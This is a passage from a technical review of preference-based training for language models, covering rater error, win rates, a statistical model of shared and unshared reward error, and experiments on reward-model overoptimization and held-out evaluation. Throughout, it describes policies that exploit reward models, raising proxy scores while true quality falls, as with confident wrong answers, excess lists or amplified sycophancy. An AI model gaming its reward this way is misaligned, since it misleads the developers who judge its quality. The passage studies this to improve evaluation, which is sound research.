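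The raters also don't necessarily represent the people the model affects. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its paid raters, the researchers who wrote the instructions and, through the choice of prompts, OpenAI's customers. They don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

Even if raters were perfectly informed and representative, win rate would not fully measure how much users value an answer, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer answer X to answer Y, valuing them at 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. If the first group picks X 88% of the time and the second almost never does, X wins 53% of comparisons. Yet its average value to users is 0.36, against 0.64 for Y.

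Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this can get. They measure distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a training method delivers. It depends on $\beta$, which sets how reliably each user picks the answer they value more and is 10 in the example above. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$, or 5 in the example. Standard preference training does worse, with a distortion of at least about $\beta$ even without a KL penalty and possibly far more with one. Nash learning, which trains a policy to win against the strongest available opponent, achieves the minimum distortion. Since Zhang and Ranganath classify Nash learning as a form of win-rate optimization, this result supports win rates as a way to use comparisons. However, even a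 policy that makes the best possible use of comparisons can serve its users poorly on average.

### Tone, summaries and questions nobody checks

How well preference can stand in for the target depends on the task. If someone asks a model to make an email sound warmer and then picks one of two drafts to send, that choice nearly settles which draft is better, because "better" here means little more than what the person prefers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) suggests that human feedback has the greatest advantage in such cases, where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules.

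Substitutes for asking people what they prefer can also be poor. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 language models averaged 53.9% accuracy at predicting which of two pieces of writing people preferred, barely better than guessing. The main difficulty with tone is deciding whose taste to count. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), more than 3,000 people in five countries compared answers and were told to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Those instructions suit a matter of taste, but a single win rate would still average over people who want different things.

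A summary should be faithful to the original regardless of the rater's taste, and a rater who has read the original is well placed to judge whether it is. Stiennon and colleagues also had raters score summaries separately for coverage, accuracy and coherence. The preference-trained models beat those that had only imitated human summaries on all three, most clearly on coverage. They considered mistakes in such summaries fairly easy to spot, though later evidence that evaluators miss many critical errors suggests this was optimistic. In this task, the rater's preference is evidence of quality but does not define it, so it can be wrong in a way that a preference about tone hardly can. A win is good evidence to the extent that the rater read carefully.

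Suppose a rater who knows no medicine compares two confident answers to a medical question. The target is a correct answer, but the rater can only judge how the answers look. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports that the researchers did not expect their raters to do much fact-checking, and that the raters often preferred answers with broken web links.

People can misjudge answers even when they are about to use them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, gave 126 people mathematics and trivia questions with two model-written plans for solving each one. Participants said which plan would help them more, then worked from one assigned at random. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise may explain some of the shortfall,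 since each plan was tried only about seven times. But participants also did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, so the result can't be explained simply by different plans suiting different people.

A defender of win rates can reply that Balepur and colleagues asked participants for their preferences too early. If participants had tried both plans before choosing, their preferences would have been better informed, and the proof would still apply. This is a good reply because it keeps the win rate and improves the conditions in which raters choose, for example by giving them sources, tools or more time. But a developer needs some reason to think that the new conditions are better, and the win rate can't provide one because each set of conditions produces its own win rate.

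### Whether every standard is somebody's judgement

If the developer says that the new conditions are better because raters make fewer factual mistakes, the defender can answer that someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. A specialist who checks a medical answer is making a judgement, and so is a programmer who decides which tests a piece of code must pass. Even the standards of a good assistant, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use instead of preferences, would come from agreement among people. If all these standards rest on judgement, the defender sees no reason to rank them above the raters' judgements.

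Economists have long worked without a judgement-free standard. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) describes surveys that ask what people would pay for something like cleaner water, where no correct figure exists. Economists instead test whether the answers are consistent, for example whether people want less at a higher price and offer more for a larger improvement. Alexander and Kling applied such tests to language models, using a published survey on water quality. Two older models failed the most basic test at a household income of $75,000, while the two newest passed every test that could be scored. They conclude that passing shows a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct.

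The defender is right that a critic cannot dismiss raters merely for exercising judgement. The critic has to explain why another judgement is better for the purpose, and for the tone of an email there may be no such explanation. But it doesn't follow that all judgements are equally good, or that they fail in the same cases. Specialists make mistakes, but one who looks up a drug's dosage is less likely than a lay rater to accept a wrong figure because it sounds confident. A programmer may write a poor test, but persuasive documentation won't affect whether the code passes it. Such checks can be useful evidence even if every standard depends on some judgement.

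A critic can also argue that some recorded preferences are mistaken by the raters' own standards, as when a rater chose an answer believing it was true and would switch on learning it was false. The developer can test for this by showing raters the relevant facts and asking them to choose again. Few people would change their minds about which email sounds warmer, but many would probably change their minds about a medical answer.

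## How optimization separates the training reward from the target

A rater who slightly overrates confident answers does little harm in any one comparison. Training on thousands of such comparisons can do much more harm, because it makes high-scoring answers more common, including some that score highly only because raters overrated them. A simple statistical model shows how much of a gain in training reward reflects improvement on the target, and how much of the rest a new evaluator would detect.

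### Shared and unshared error

Suppose that a policy can give many different answers to a prompt, and write the training reward of each answer as

$$P = T + S + e_1$$

Here $T$ is the answer's quality on the target, $S$ is the error that the training reward shares with the evaluator, and $e_1$ is error found only in the training reward. An evaluator who took no part in training scores the same answer as

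$$E = T + S + e_2$$

where $e_2$ is the evaluator's own unshared error. For a medical question, $T$ might be accuracy, $S$ the credit that raters in both training and testing give to a confident tone, and $e_1$ the credit that only the reward model gives to a stock phrase. Each term is a deviation from the policy's average answer, so its mean is zero. Assume for now that the four terms are independent and follow normal distributions.

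Best-of-$N$ sampling keeps an answer whose $P$ is, on average, $i$ standard deviations above the mean. Here $i$, the intensity of selection, is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four answers, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64.

$T$ and $E$ rise only to the extent that they vary together with $P$. When $P$ is one unit higher, another normal quantity $X$ is higher on average by $\text{cov}(X, P)/\text{var}(P)$. The covariance of $T$ with $P$ is just $\text{var}(T)$, because $T$ is independent of the other terms. The covariance of $E$ with $P$ is $\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(S)$, because $e_1$ and $e_2$ have nothing in common. The average gains are therefore

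$$\Delta P = i\,\text{sd}(P), \qquad \Delta E = i\,\frac{\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(S)}{\text{sd}(P)}, \qquad \Delta T = i\,\frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{sd}(P)}$$

Let the target $T$ and the shared error $S$ each have a variance of 1, and let the unshared error $e_1$ have a variance of 2. The training reward $P$ then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Best-of-16 raises the training reward by about 3.5, the evaluator's score by 1.8 and the target by 0.9. Half of the gain in training reward is unshared error, a quarter is shared error and a quarter is real improvement. Using a fresh evaluator lowers the measured gain from 3.5 to 1.8, which is still twice the real improvement.

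The mechanism doesn't depend on normal distributions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that best-of-N makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the original policy's answers, the behaviour covaries positively with a power of the answer's reward rank. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential function of its reward, and the sign of the behaviour's covariance with that multiplier determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. Both results hold whether or not the behaviour deserves its reward.

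### What the evaluator cannot separate

The formula for $\Delta E$ depends on $\text{var}(T)$ and $\text{var}(S)$ only through their sum. Suppose this sum stays at 2 while the split between target and shared error changes. Suppose also that $e_2$ has a variance of 2, and that the evaluator compares each best-of-16 answer with one random answer from the same policy.

| var T | var S | Gain in training reward | Gain in evaluator's score | Win rate | Gain on target |
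|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 74% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 74% | 0.9 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 74% | 0 |

Every number the developer can observe is the same in all three cases. The bottom row is hypothesis B from the earlier calculation, in which the model improved only in what raters reward.

Adding evaluators to the training signal has a similar limit. Averaging several reward models shrinks $e_1$ when their errors are independent, but it doesn't remove errors that they all make. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that averaging the judgements of four language models made the training reward smoother, but the trained model still learned to exploit all four at once.

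Real improvement and exploitation can also increase together, as in the middle row. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies that succeeded at their tasks more often as training went on, while one failure also became more common. The experimenters could see both trends because they measured them in the simulator and not from the reward. They would have missed the failure if they had tracked only the success rate.

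### When the target falls

In the cases so far, selection has raised the target whenever there was real quality to select for. It has done so inefficiently, but more selection has never lowered the target. The target can fall only if at least one of the assumptions fails.

Suppose first that $T$ and $S$ are correlated, as they would be if confident answers tended to be wrong. The covariance of $T$ with $P$ becomes $\text{var}(T) + \text{cov}(T, S)$, so selection lowers the target when

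$$\text{cov}(T, S) < -\text{var}(T)$$

This condition is demanding because it requires a correlation between $T$ and $S$ below $-\text{sd}(T)/\text{sd}(S)$, which is impossible unless the shared error varies more than the target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) likewise shows that when the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more, pushing a measure ever higher keeps raising the goal, whatever their correlation. But if $S$ has a standard deviation of 2, $T$ has one of 1, and their correlation is −0.7, best-of-16 lowers the target by about 0.3 while raising the evaluator's score by 1.9. A negative correlation between $T$ and $e_1$ can lower the target in the same way, though a fresh evaluator is then more likely to detect the drop.

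With normal terms, every change is proportional to $i$, so the target either falls from the start or never falls. For it to improve at first and then get worse, the terms must depart from normality in some way, and a very simple departure is enough.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The policy writes a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, but a spurious feature causes it to rank the bad answer above both. The reward looks informative on ordinary samples because the bad answer rarely appears. The table below shows the results of applying best-of-N to this example. The baseline is a random answer from the original policy, and ties count as half a win.

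| N | Average quality | Win rate if the evaluator shares the error | Win rate if the evaluator judges quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 73% | 67% |
| 16 | 0.76 | 81% | 55% |
| 64 | 0.54 | 92% | 21% |

With few samples, selection mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. But the chance that at least one sample is bad rises from 8% with four samples to 73% with 64, and a bad answer gets the highest reward whenever one is present. An evaluator without the reward's error would notice the decline in quality by $N = 16$, but if the evaluator shares the error, the win rate keeps rising as the answers get worse.

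Much of the theoretical work concerns another departure from normality, heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has a much lighter tail, selecting for ever higher rewards eventually brings the average target back to its starting value. An extremely high reward is then almost always due to an extreme error, so it carries almost no information about the target. A KL penalty may not help, because a policy can reach any average reward while staying very close to the starting policy if it very rarely gives an extremely overrated answer. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the average target rise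 indefinitely.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), sounds more pessimistic. They find that when a measure's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the measure and the target become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. As a rough guide, they suggest that even a 0.9 correlation between the two may not justify keeping fewer than the top 49% of options. The two results are compatible because, with independent heavy-tailed errors, the target can rise and then fall back towards its starting value. Selecting further is then worse than stopping earlier, but it doesn't leave the target below where it began.

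Selection can push the target below its starting point only if the error depends on the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors occur where the target is lowest, so selection drives the target to its minimum. Dependence can also cause problems without heavy tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies widely for middling answers and not at all for very good or very bad ones. Among answers with very high rewards, overrated middling ones far outnumber excellent ones, so strong selection returns the target to its average.

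Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written token sequences. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, but using the highest-scoring one for 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). They did not search every possible sequence, so rarer and more extreme errors may exist. Still, on this evidence, dependence between error and quality is the more likely danger.

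### Gold and proxy reward models

Testing this with people would be expensive, because each point on a curve takes many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold score changed.

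The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. One sample question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidate answers, a small proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a gold score of −0.34. Scores on individual questions are erratic, and the gold score for this one later recovered, but the rise and fall is clear in averages over many questions.

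Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-N, the divergence is approximately $\log N - (N-1)/N$. They found that the average gold score follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

for best-of-N, and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

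for reinforcement learning. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25 in the best-of-N formula, the gold score would peak at 1 when $d$ was 2, which takes about 150 samples, and would return to zero when $d$ was 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. That is a more demanding test than fitting a curve to data already in hand.

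If all the terms were normal, the gold score in best-of-N would be close to a straight line in $d$, with $\beta$ near zero, because $i$ grows almost in proportion to $d$. Gao and colleagues prove a version of the formula for $\Delta T$ with a single error term, and conclude that their falling curves must have another cause. They suspect that the policy moves into kinds of text on which the proxy had no training. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly attribute the decline to dependence between error and quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

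Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and the gold scores of policies optimized against them declined less. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

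Later experiments have found the same pattern with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from checklists of what a good answer should contain. In the medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. Performance can also decline without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 as its proxy reward improved. Its KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a KL penalty would hardly have reflected the change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. For example, an error that adds the same amount to every answer's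 reward doesn't affect which answer best-of-N picks.

### The error that gold models leave out

In these experiments, the gold model both supplies the labels, as raters would, and defines the truth. The design therefore cannot represent errors in the labels, so $S$ is zero in the model above.

Gao and colleagues distinguish the mismatch between a reward model and its labels from the mismatch between those labels and what people actually want. They measured only the first, and they call this the main limitation of their work. Their example of the second is a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

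The gold model was itself trained on the choices of InstructGPT's raters, so outside the experiment its score would be closer to $E$ than to $T$. In the worked example, an experiment of this kind would detect the difference between 3.5 and 1.8 but not the one between 1.8 and 0.9. A falling gold score therefore shows damage that fresh raters could in principle notice, but a rising score doesn't establish how much of the gain is shared error.

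The experiments may also understate unshared error. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and the proxies from the same GPT-3 family, and caution that their results might not carry over to real settings because of correlations between reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) later found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same answers.

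### Overoptimization and overfitting

Overoptimization is easy to mistake for overfitting because in both cases a score improves while what it should measure gets worse. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the score on a finite sample and the goal is performance on data outside that sample.

Part of $e_1$ comes from overfitting in the reward model, and more data reduces that part. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, but training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

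But a policy can be overoptimized without being overfitted. Best-of-N doesn't train the policy, so the policy cannot have memorized anything, but the gold score still falls. Overoptimization can also happen on new prompts, because a reward model that has learned that longer is better will overrate long answers to any prompt.

When raters share an error, optimization can lower the target even without overfitting. Suppose a reward model has seen unlimited comparisons and predicts new raters' choices perfectly, so that neither it nor the policy overfits. If those raters reward confidence, and confident answers are wrong often enough to meet the covariance condition above, optimizing the reward will still lower the target. Fresh comparisons from similar raters won't reveal the decline.

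### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the gold score but saw no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

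The formula combines two limits, both derived for gold rewards that follow a normal distribution. First, a policy that stays within $K$ of its starting point can raise its average reward by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most $\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ standard deviations. The full result also accounts for only some of the answers being relevant to a given prompt.

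Whichever limit is lower determines the gain. With 10,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is about 9.2, so by this rule a KL divergence much beyond 9 nats adds no gain and risks overoptimization. At only 4 nats, the policy would not make full use of the comparisons.

To test the part of the formula that concerns data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and applied best-of-$N$ to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across all values of $N$.

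For the smallest proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. This is strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker because $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%. When the labels were noisy, with about a third disagreeing with the gold ranking, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxies slightly better. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the larger proxies better when the labels were noiseless.

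Two features of the experiment make the formula harder to apply. Aouad and colleagues chose the best $N$ using the gold score, which a developer working with real raters cannot do. They also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so some of the benefit may have come from more varied prompts. They left tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

Even taken at face value, the formula implies that collecting more comparisons is an expensive remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the cost by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. If the labels contain shared error, more comparisons of the same kind make the reward model reproduce that error more accurately.

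### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often collect comparisons in several rounds. They train a policy, have raters compare its new answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and optimize again. The new comparisons cover the kinds of answer the latest policy gives, including any that exploited the reward model's earlier mistakes.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, and the coefficients stay constant, the final gold score is higher than after a single round by

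$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$$

Because the logarithm grows more slowly as rounds are added, going from one round to two helps more than going from two to three. Extra rounds reduce only the loss that $\beta$ represents. They don't change $\alpha$, so the ordinary inefficiency of selecting partly on noise remains.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for the raters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold score collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, with the methods that restarted the policy each round, the gold score stayed positive even at large KL divergences.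 The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization.

The most reliable method was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far, and to restart the policy each round from the supervised fine-tuned model, before any reinforcement learning. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues optimized at length in every round, so these policies could start a new round already badly overoptimized. Gao and colleagues assumed in their estimate that each round continues from the last but covers only a fraction of the distance, so these results don't cleanly test it.

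All four rounds used the same gold model, so the truth stayed fixed and the proxies could only get closer to it. With people, each round would instead bring the reward model closer to the raters, including whatever they get wrong. Returning to the best-of-16 example, suppose that repeated rounds gradually remove the unshared error while $T$ and $S$ keep their variances of 1:

| var e₁ | Gain in training reward | Gain in evaluator's score | Gain on target |
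|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The rounds are worthwhile because the target gains about 40% more by the end. The gap between the training reward and the evaluator's score, which the developer can measure, shrinks from 1.8 to zero. But the gap between the evaluator's score and the target, which the developer cannot measure this way, grows from 0.9 to 1.25. In the last row, the scores from the reward model and the fresh raters both overstate the improvement by a factor of two.

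## What held-out raters and held-out reward models can show

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested whether a preference-trained model had merely adapted to the raters or reward model used to train it. OpenAI used raters who had supplied no training data. Anthropic trained a second reward model on comparisons not used to train the first. Both designs can reveal errors that the held-out raters or reward model don't share with the originals, but some shared errors remain undetected. Those errors differ between the two designs.

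### InstructGPT's new labelers

The raters who gave InstructGPT its 85% win rate over GPT-3 had also helped train it. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, through Upwork and Scale AI. This team wrote example answers, ranked the answers used to train the reward model and carried out the main evaluations. The test prompts were new, and the researchers split prompts by customer so that no customer's prompts appeared in both training and testing. Customers had written these prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The reward model also influenced the stronger baseline, GPT-3 with a helpful prefix. Two of the researchers competed to write the prefix, and the team used the reward model's score to pick the winner.

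InstructGPT was trained on data from about forty labelers, and it could have learned to satisfy their particular tastes without pleasing anyone else. To check for this, OpenAI hired a separate group of labelers who came from the same vendors but had produced no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

The new labelers also skipped the screening test. To join the original team, candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement, and write careful answers to sensitive prompts. The new labelers weren't chosen for their taste, so their verdict also counts against the explanation that the researchers picked people who shared their taste, trained a model to match it and then asked the same people to approve the result. The new labelers agreed with one another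 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labelers, so they weren't choosing at random.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the reward model had learned labelers' personal tastes. They divided their labelers into five groups and, for each group, trained a reward model on the other four and tested it on the one left out. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of left-out labelers 69.6% of the time. The 2.8-point gap roughly measures how much the models had learned about individuals. They predicted a left-out labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler's choice would have. This test doesn't measure the effect of screening, because it used only the original team.

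The earlier calculation shows how much the new labelers' verdict should change a developer's mind. It gave hypothesis B, that the model improved only in what raters reward, a starting probability of 0.4. Suppose this divides into 0.1 that the model learned the original labelers' particular tastes and 0.3 that it learned habits common to contractors doing such work. After the first win, these probabilities are about 0.12 and 0.35, and the probability of real improvement is 0.52. Suppose also that new labelers would repeat the win with probability 0.95 if the model had really improved or had learned common habits, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. If they do repeat it, the probability that the model learned the original labelers' tastes falls to 0.03. Real improvement rises to 0.58 and common habits to 0.39, with the ratio between them unchanged.

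The researchers noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much, a fault that new labelers might well have missed. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many factors to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspected they had partly caused the hedging by telling labelers to reward epistemic humility. New labelers who followed the same instruction would tend to reward hedging too.

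### A change of instructions

During training, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because they cared most about those.

InstructGPT's win under instructions that put truthfulness first is better evidence than a win under the training instructions would have been. If the model had learned to give eager but false answers, these labelers should have marked it down whenever they noticed. A loss would have been harder to interpret, because the labelers were applying a standard that training had not emphasized.

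But the test was far from independent. The new instructions told labelers to choose a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. The main evaluation also relied on the same team, whose gaps in knowledge could make them miss the same falsehoods. The change wouldn't have exposed the hedging either, because an answer that commits to nothing is seldom false. Ouyang and colleagues say the effect of different instructions needs more study. They also tested the models on public benchmarks for truthfulness and toxicity, which don't depend on preference comparisons.

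### Two reward models from one dataset

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic say that a rigorous check would have people compare versions of the policy saved at different points in training, but that this is slow and expensive. Instead, they split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model, which they call a preference model (PM), on each half. The train PM supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, and the test PM only scored the resulting policy.

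The team made the two PMs' scores comparable by subtracting each PM's average score on a set of held-out samples. The scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the train PM scored the policy higher than the test PM did. Larger PMs were more robust than smaller ones.

The early agreement is good evidence that the policy wasn't yet exploiting chance patterns in one half of the data. The later gap shows that it had begun to exploit errors that the train preference model (PM) didn't share with the test PM. But the team split up the comparisons without separating the crowdworkers who made them. Roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data when the team decided whom to keep, so any habit of theirs would probably appear in both halves. Bai and colleagues say the experiments are not conclusive, since "the train and test PMs may exhibit correlated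 robustness failures".

A test written by Anthropic researchers revealed an error that two such models could easily share. One question was about how US presidential elections work, and it had two possible answers. One was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The other was fluent and detailed, but it gave the number of electors as 270 and the number of votes needed to win as 250, when the correct numbers are 538 and 270. The preference models strongly preferred the second answer. This was the worst of three cases in which the largest preference model was confidently wrong, and in all three it chose a thorough-sounding but misleading answer over an admission of ignorance.

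These cases were rare. The PM chose the better answer 86% of the time on the whole test, compared with an average of 75% for people. The researchers had written the misleading answer, while the PMs had trained only on model-written answers, which may explain why they did so badly on it. Still, if a policy learned to write such answers, a test PM with the same weakness would also score them highly. The researchers could see the mistake because they had decided in advance which answer was better.

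*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports another such divergence in a 4-billion-parameter policy. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its rating from a separate gold evaluator fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are not comparable, so only the directions of change can be compared. The paper warns that this doesn't establish that people would find the later answers worse.

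### When people check the reward model

Bai and colleagues also ran the more expensive check on a policy from their later experiments, in which they updated the models with new comparisons about once a week. Crowdworkers talked to two saved versions of the policy at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The team converted these choices into Elo ratings, on the same scale that chatbot leaderboards use. A one-point lead in preference model (PM) score should correspond to a lead of about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate, and a two-point lead to an 88% win rate. The policy's Elo rating rose during training, but significantly less than the PM scores predicted.

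Much of the shortfall came from a difference between the training and test conversations, rather than from the policy exploiting the PM. During training, the PM had scored single replies at the end of existing conversations, but in the crowdworkers' test, the competing versions had written every reply in the conversation. When the team had the PM score the test conversations, a large part of the shortfall disappeared. The rest is disagreement between the PM and the crowdworkers about the same replies, which is what one would expect if the policy had exploited the PM's mistakes.

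Anthropic's researchers would probably have judged the policy somewhat differently from the crowdworkers. The two groups agreed on only about 63% of 320 comparisons, although the researchers suspected the sample was unrepresentative.

The low agreement partly reflects how the team chose its crowdworkers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes two roles for raters. In the extension model, they apply the developers' judgement on a larger scale, as OpenAI's screened labelers did. In the evidence model, they provide independent evidence about which answers are good. Anthropic's project is closer to the evidence model, because the team selected crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations, not for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of crowds.

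The right held-out test depends on whether raters are supposed to extend the developers' judgement or serve as evidence. If they are extending the developers' judgement, a new group that makes the same choices shows that the developers have communicated their standard, but not that the standard is right. Agreement among raters who serve as evidence supports the standard only to the extent that they make mistakes independently.

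### What reward models inherit

Anthropic's preference models also started from language models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the experiment may therefore understate how much the policy exploited its reward. To study the effect of pretraining, they trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial parameters and the sample of text they saw. The team then made five reward models from each language model.

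Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, reward models from the same pretraining run scored its choice higher than reward models from other runs did. Given the same 16 answers, reward models from different runs disagreed about the best one more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue.

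Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data. PaLM 2's judgments showed more exploitation than the larger reward model's scores did, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. The larger reward model could evidently overestimate a policy because it had learned from the same comparisons.

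Separately pretrained reward models can still share some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. A policy trained on the combined scores of five separately pretrained reward models used lists in roughly 50% of its answers. All five models rewarded the format, probably because the policy's answers had become so different from those in the training data that the models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

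Using different comparisons may not be enough either. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma scored one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual goals, such as "freedom".

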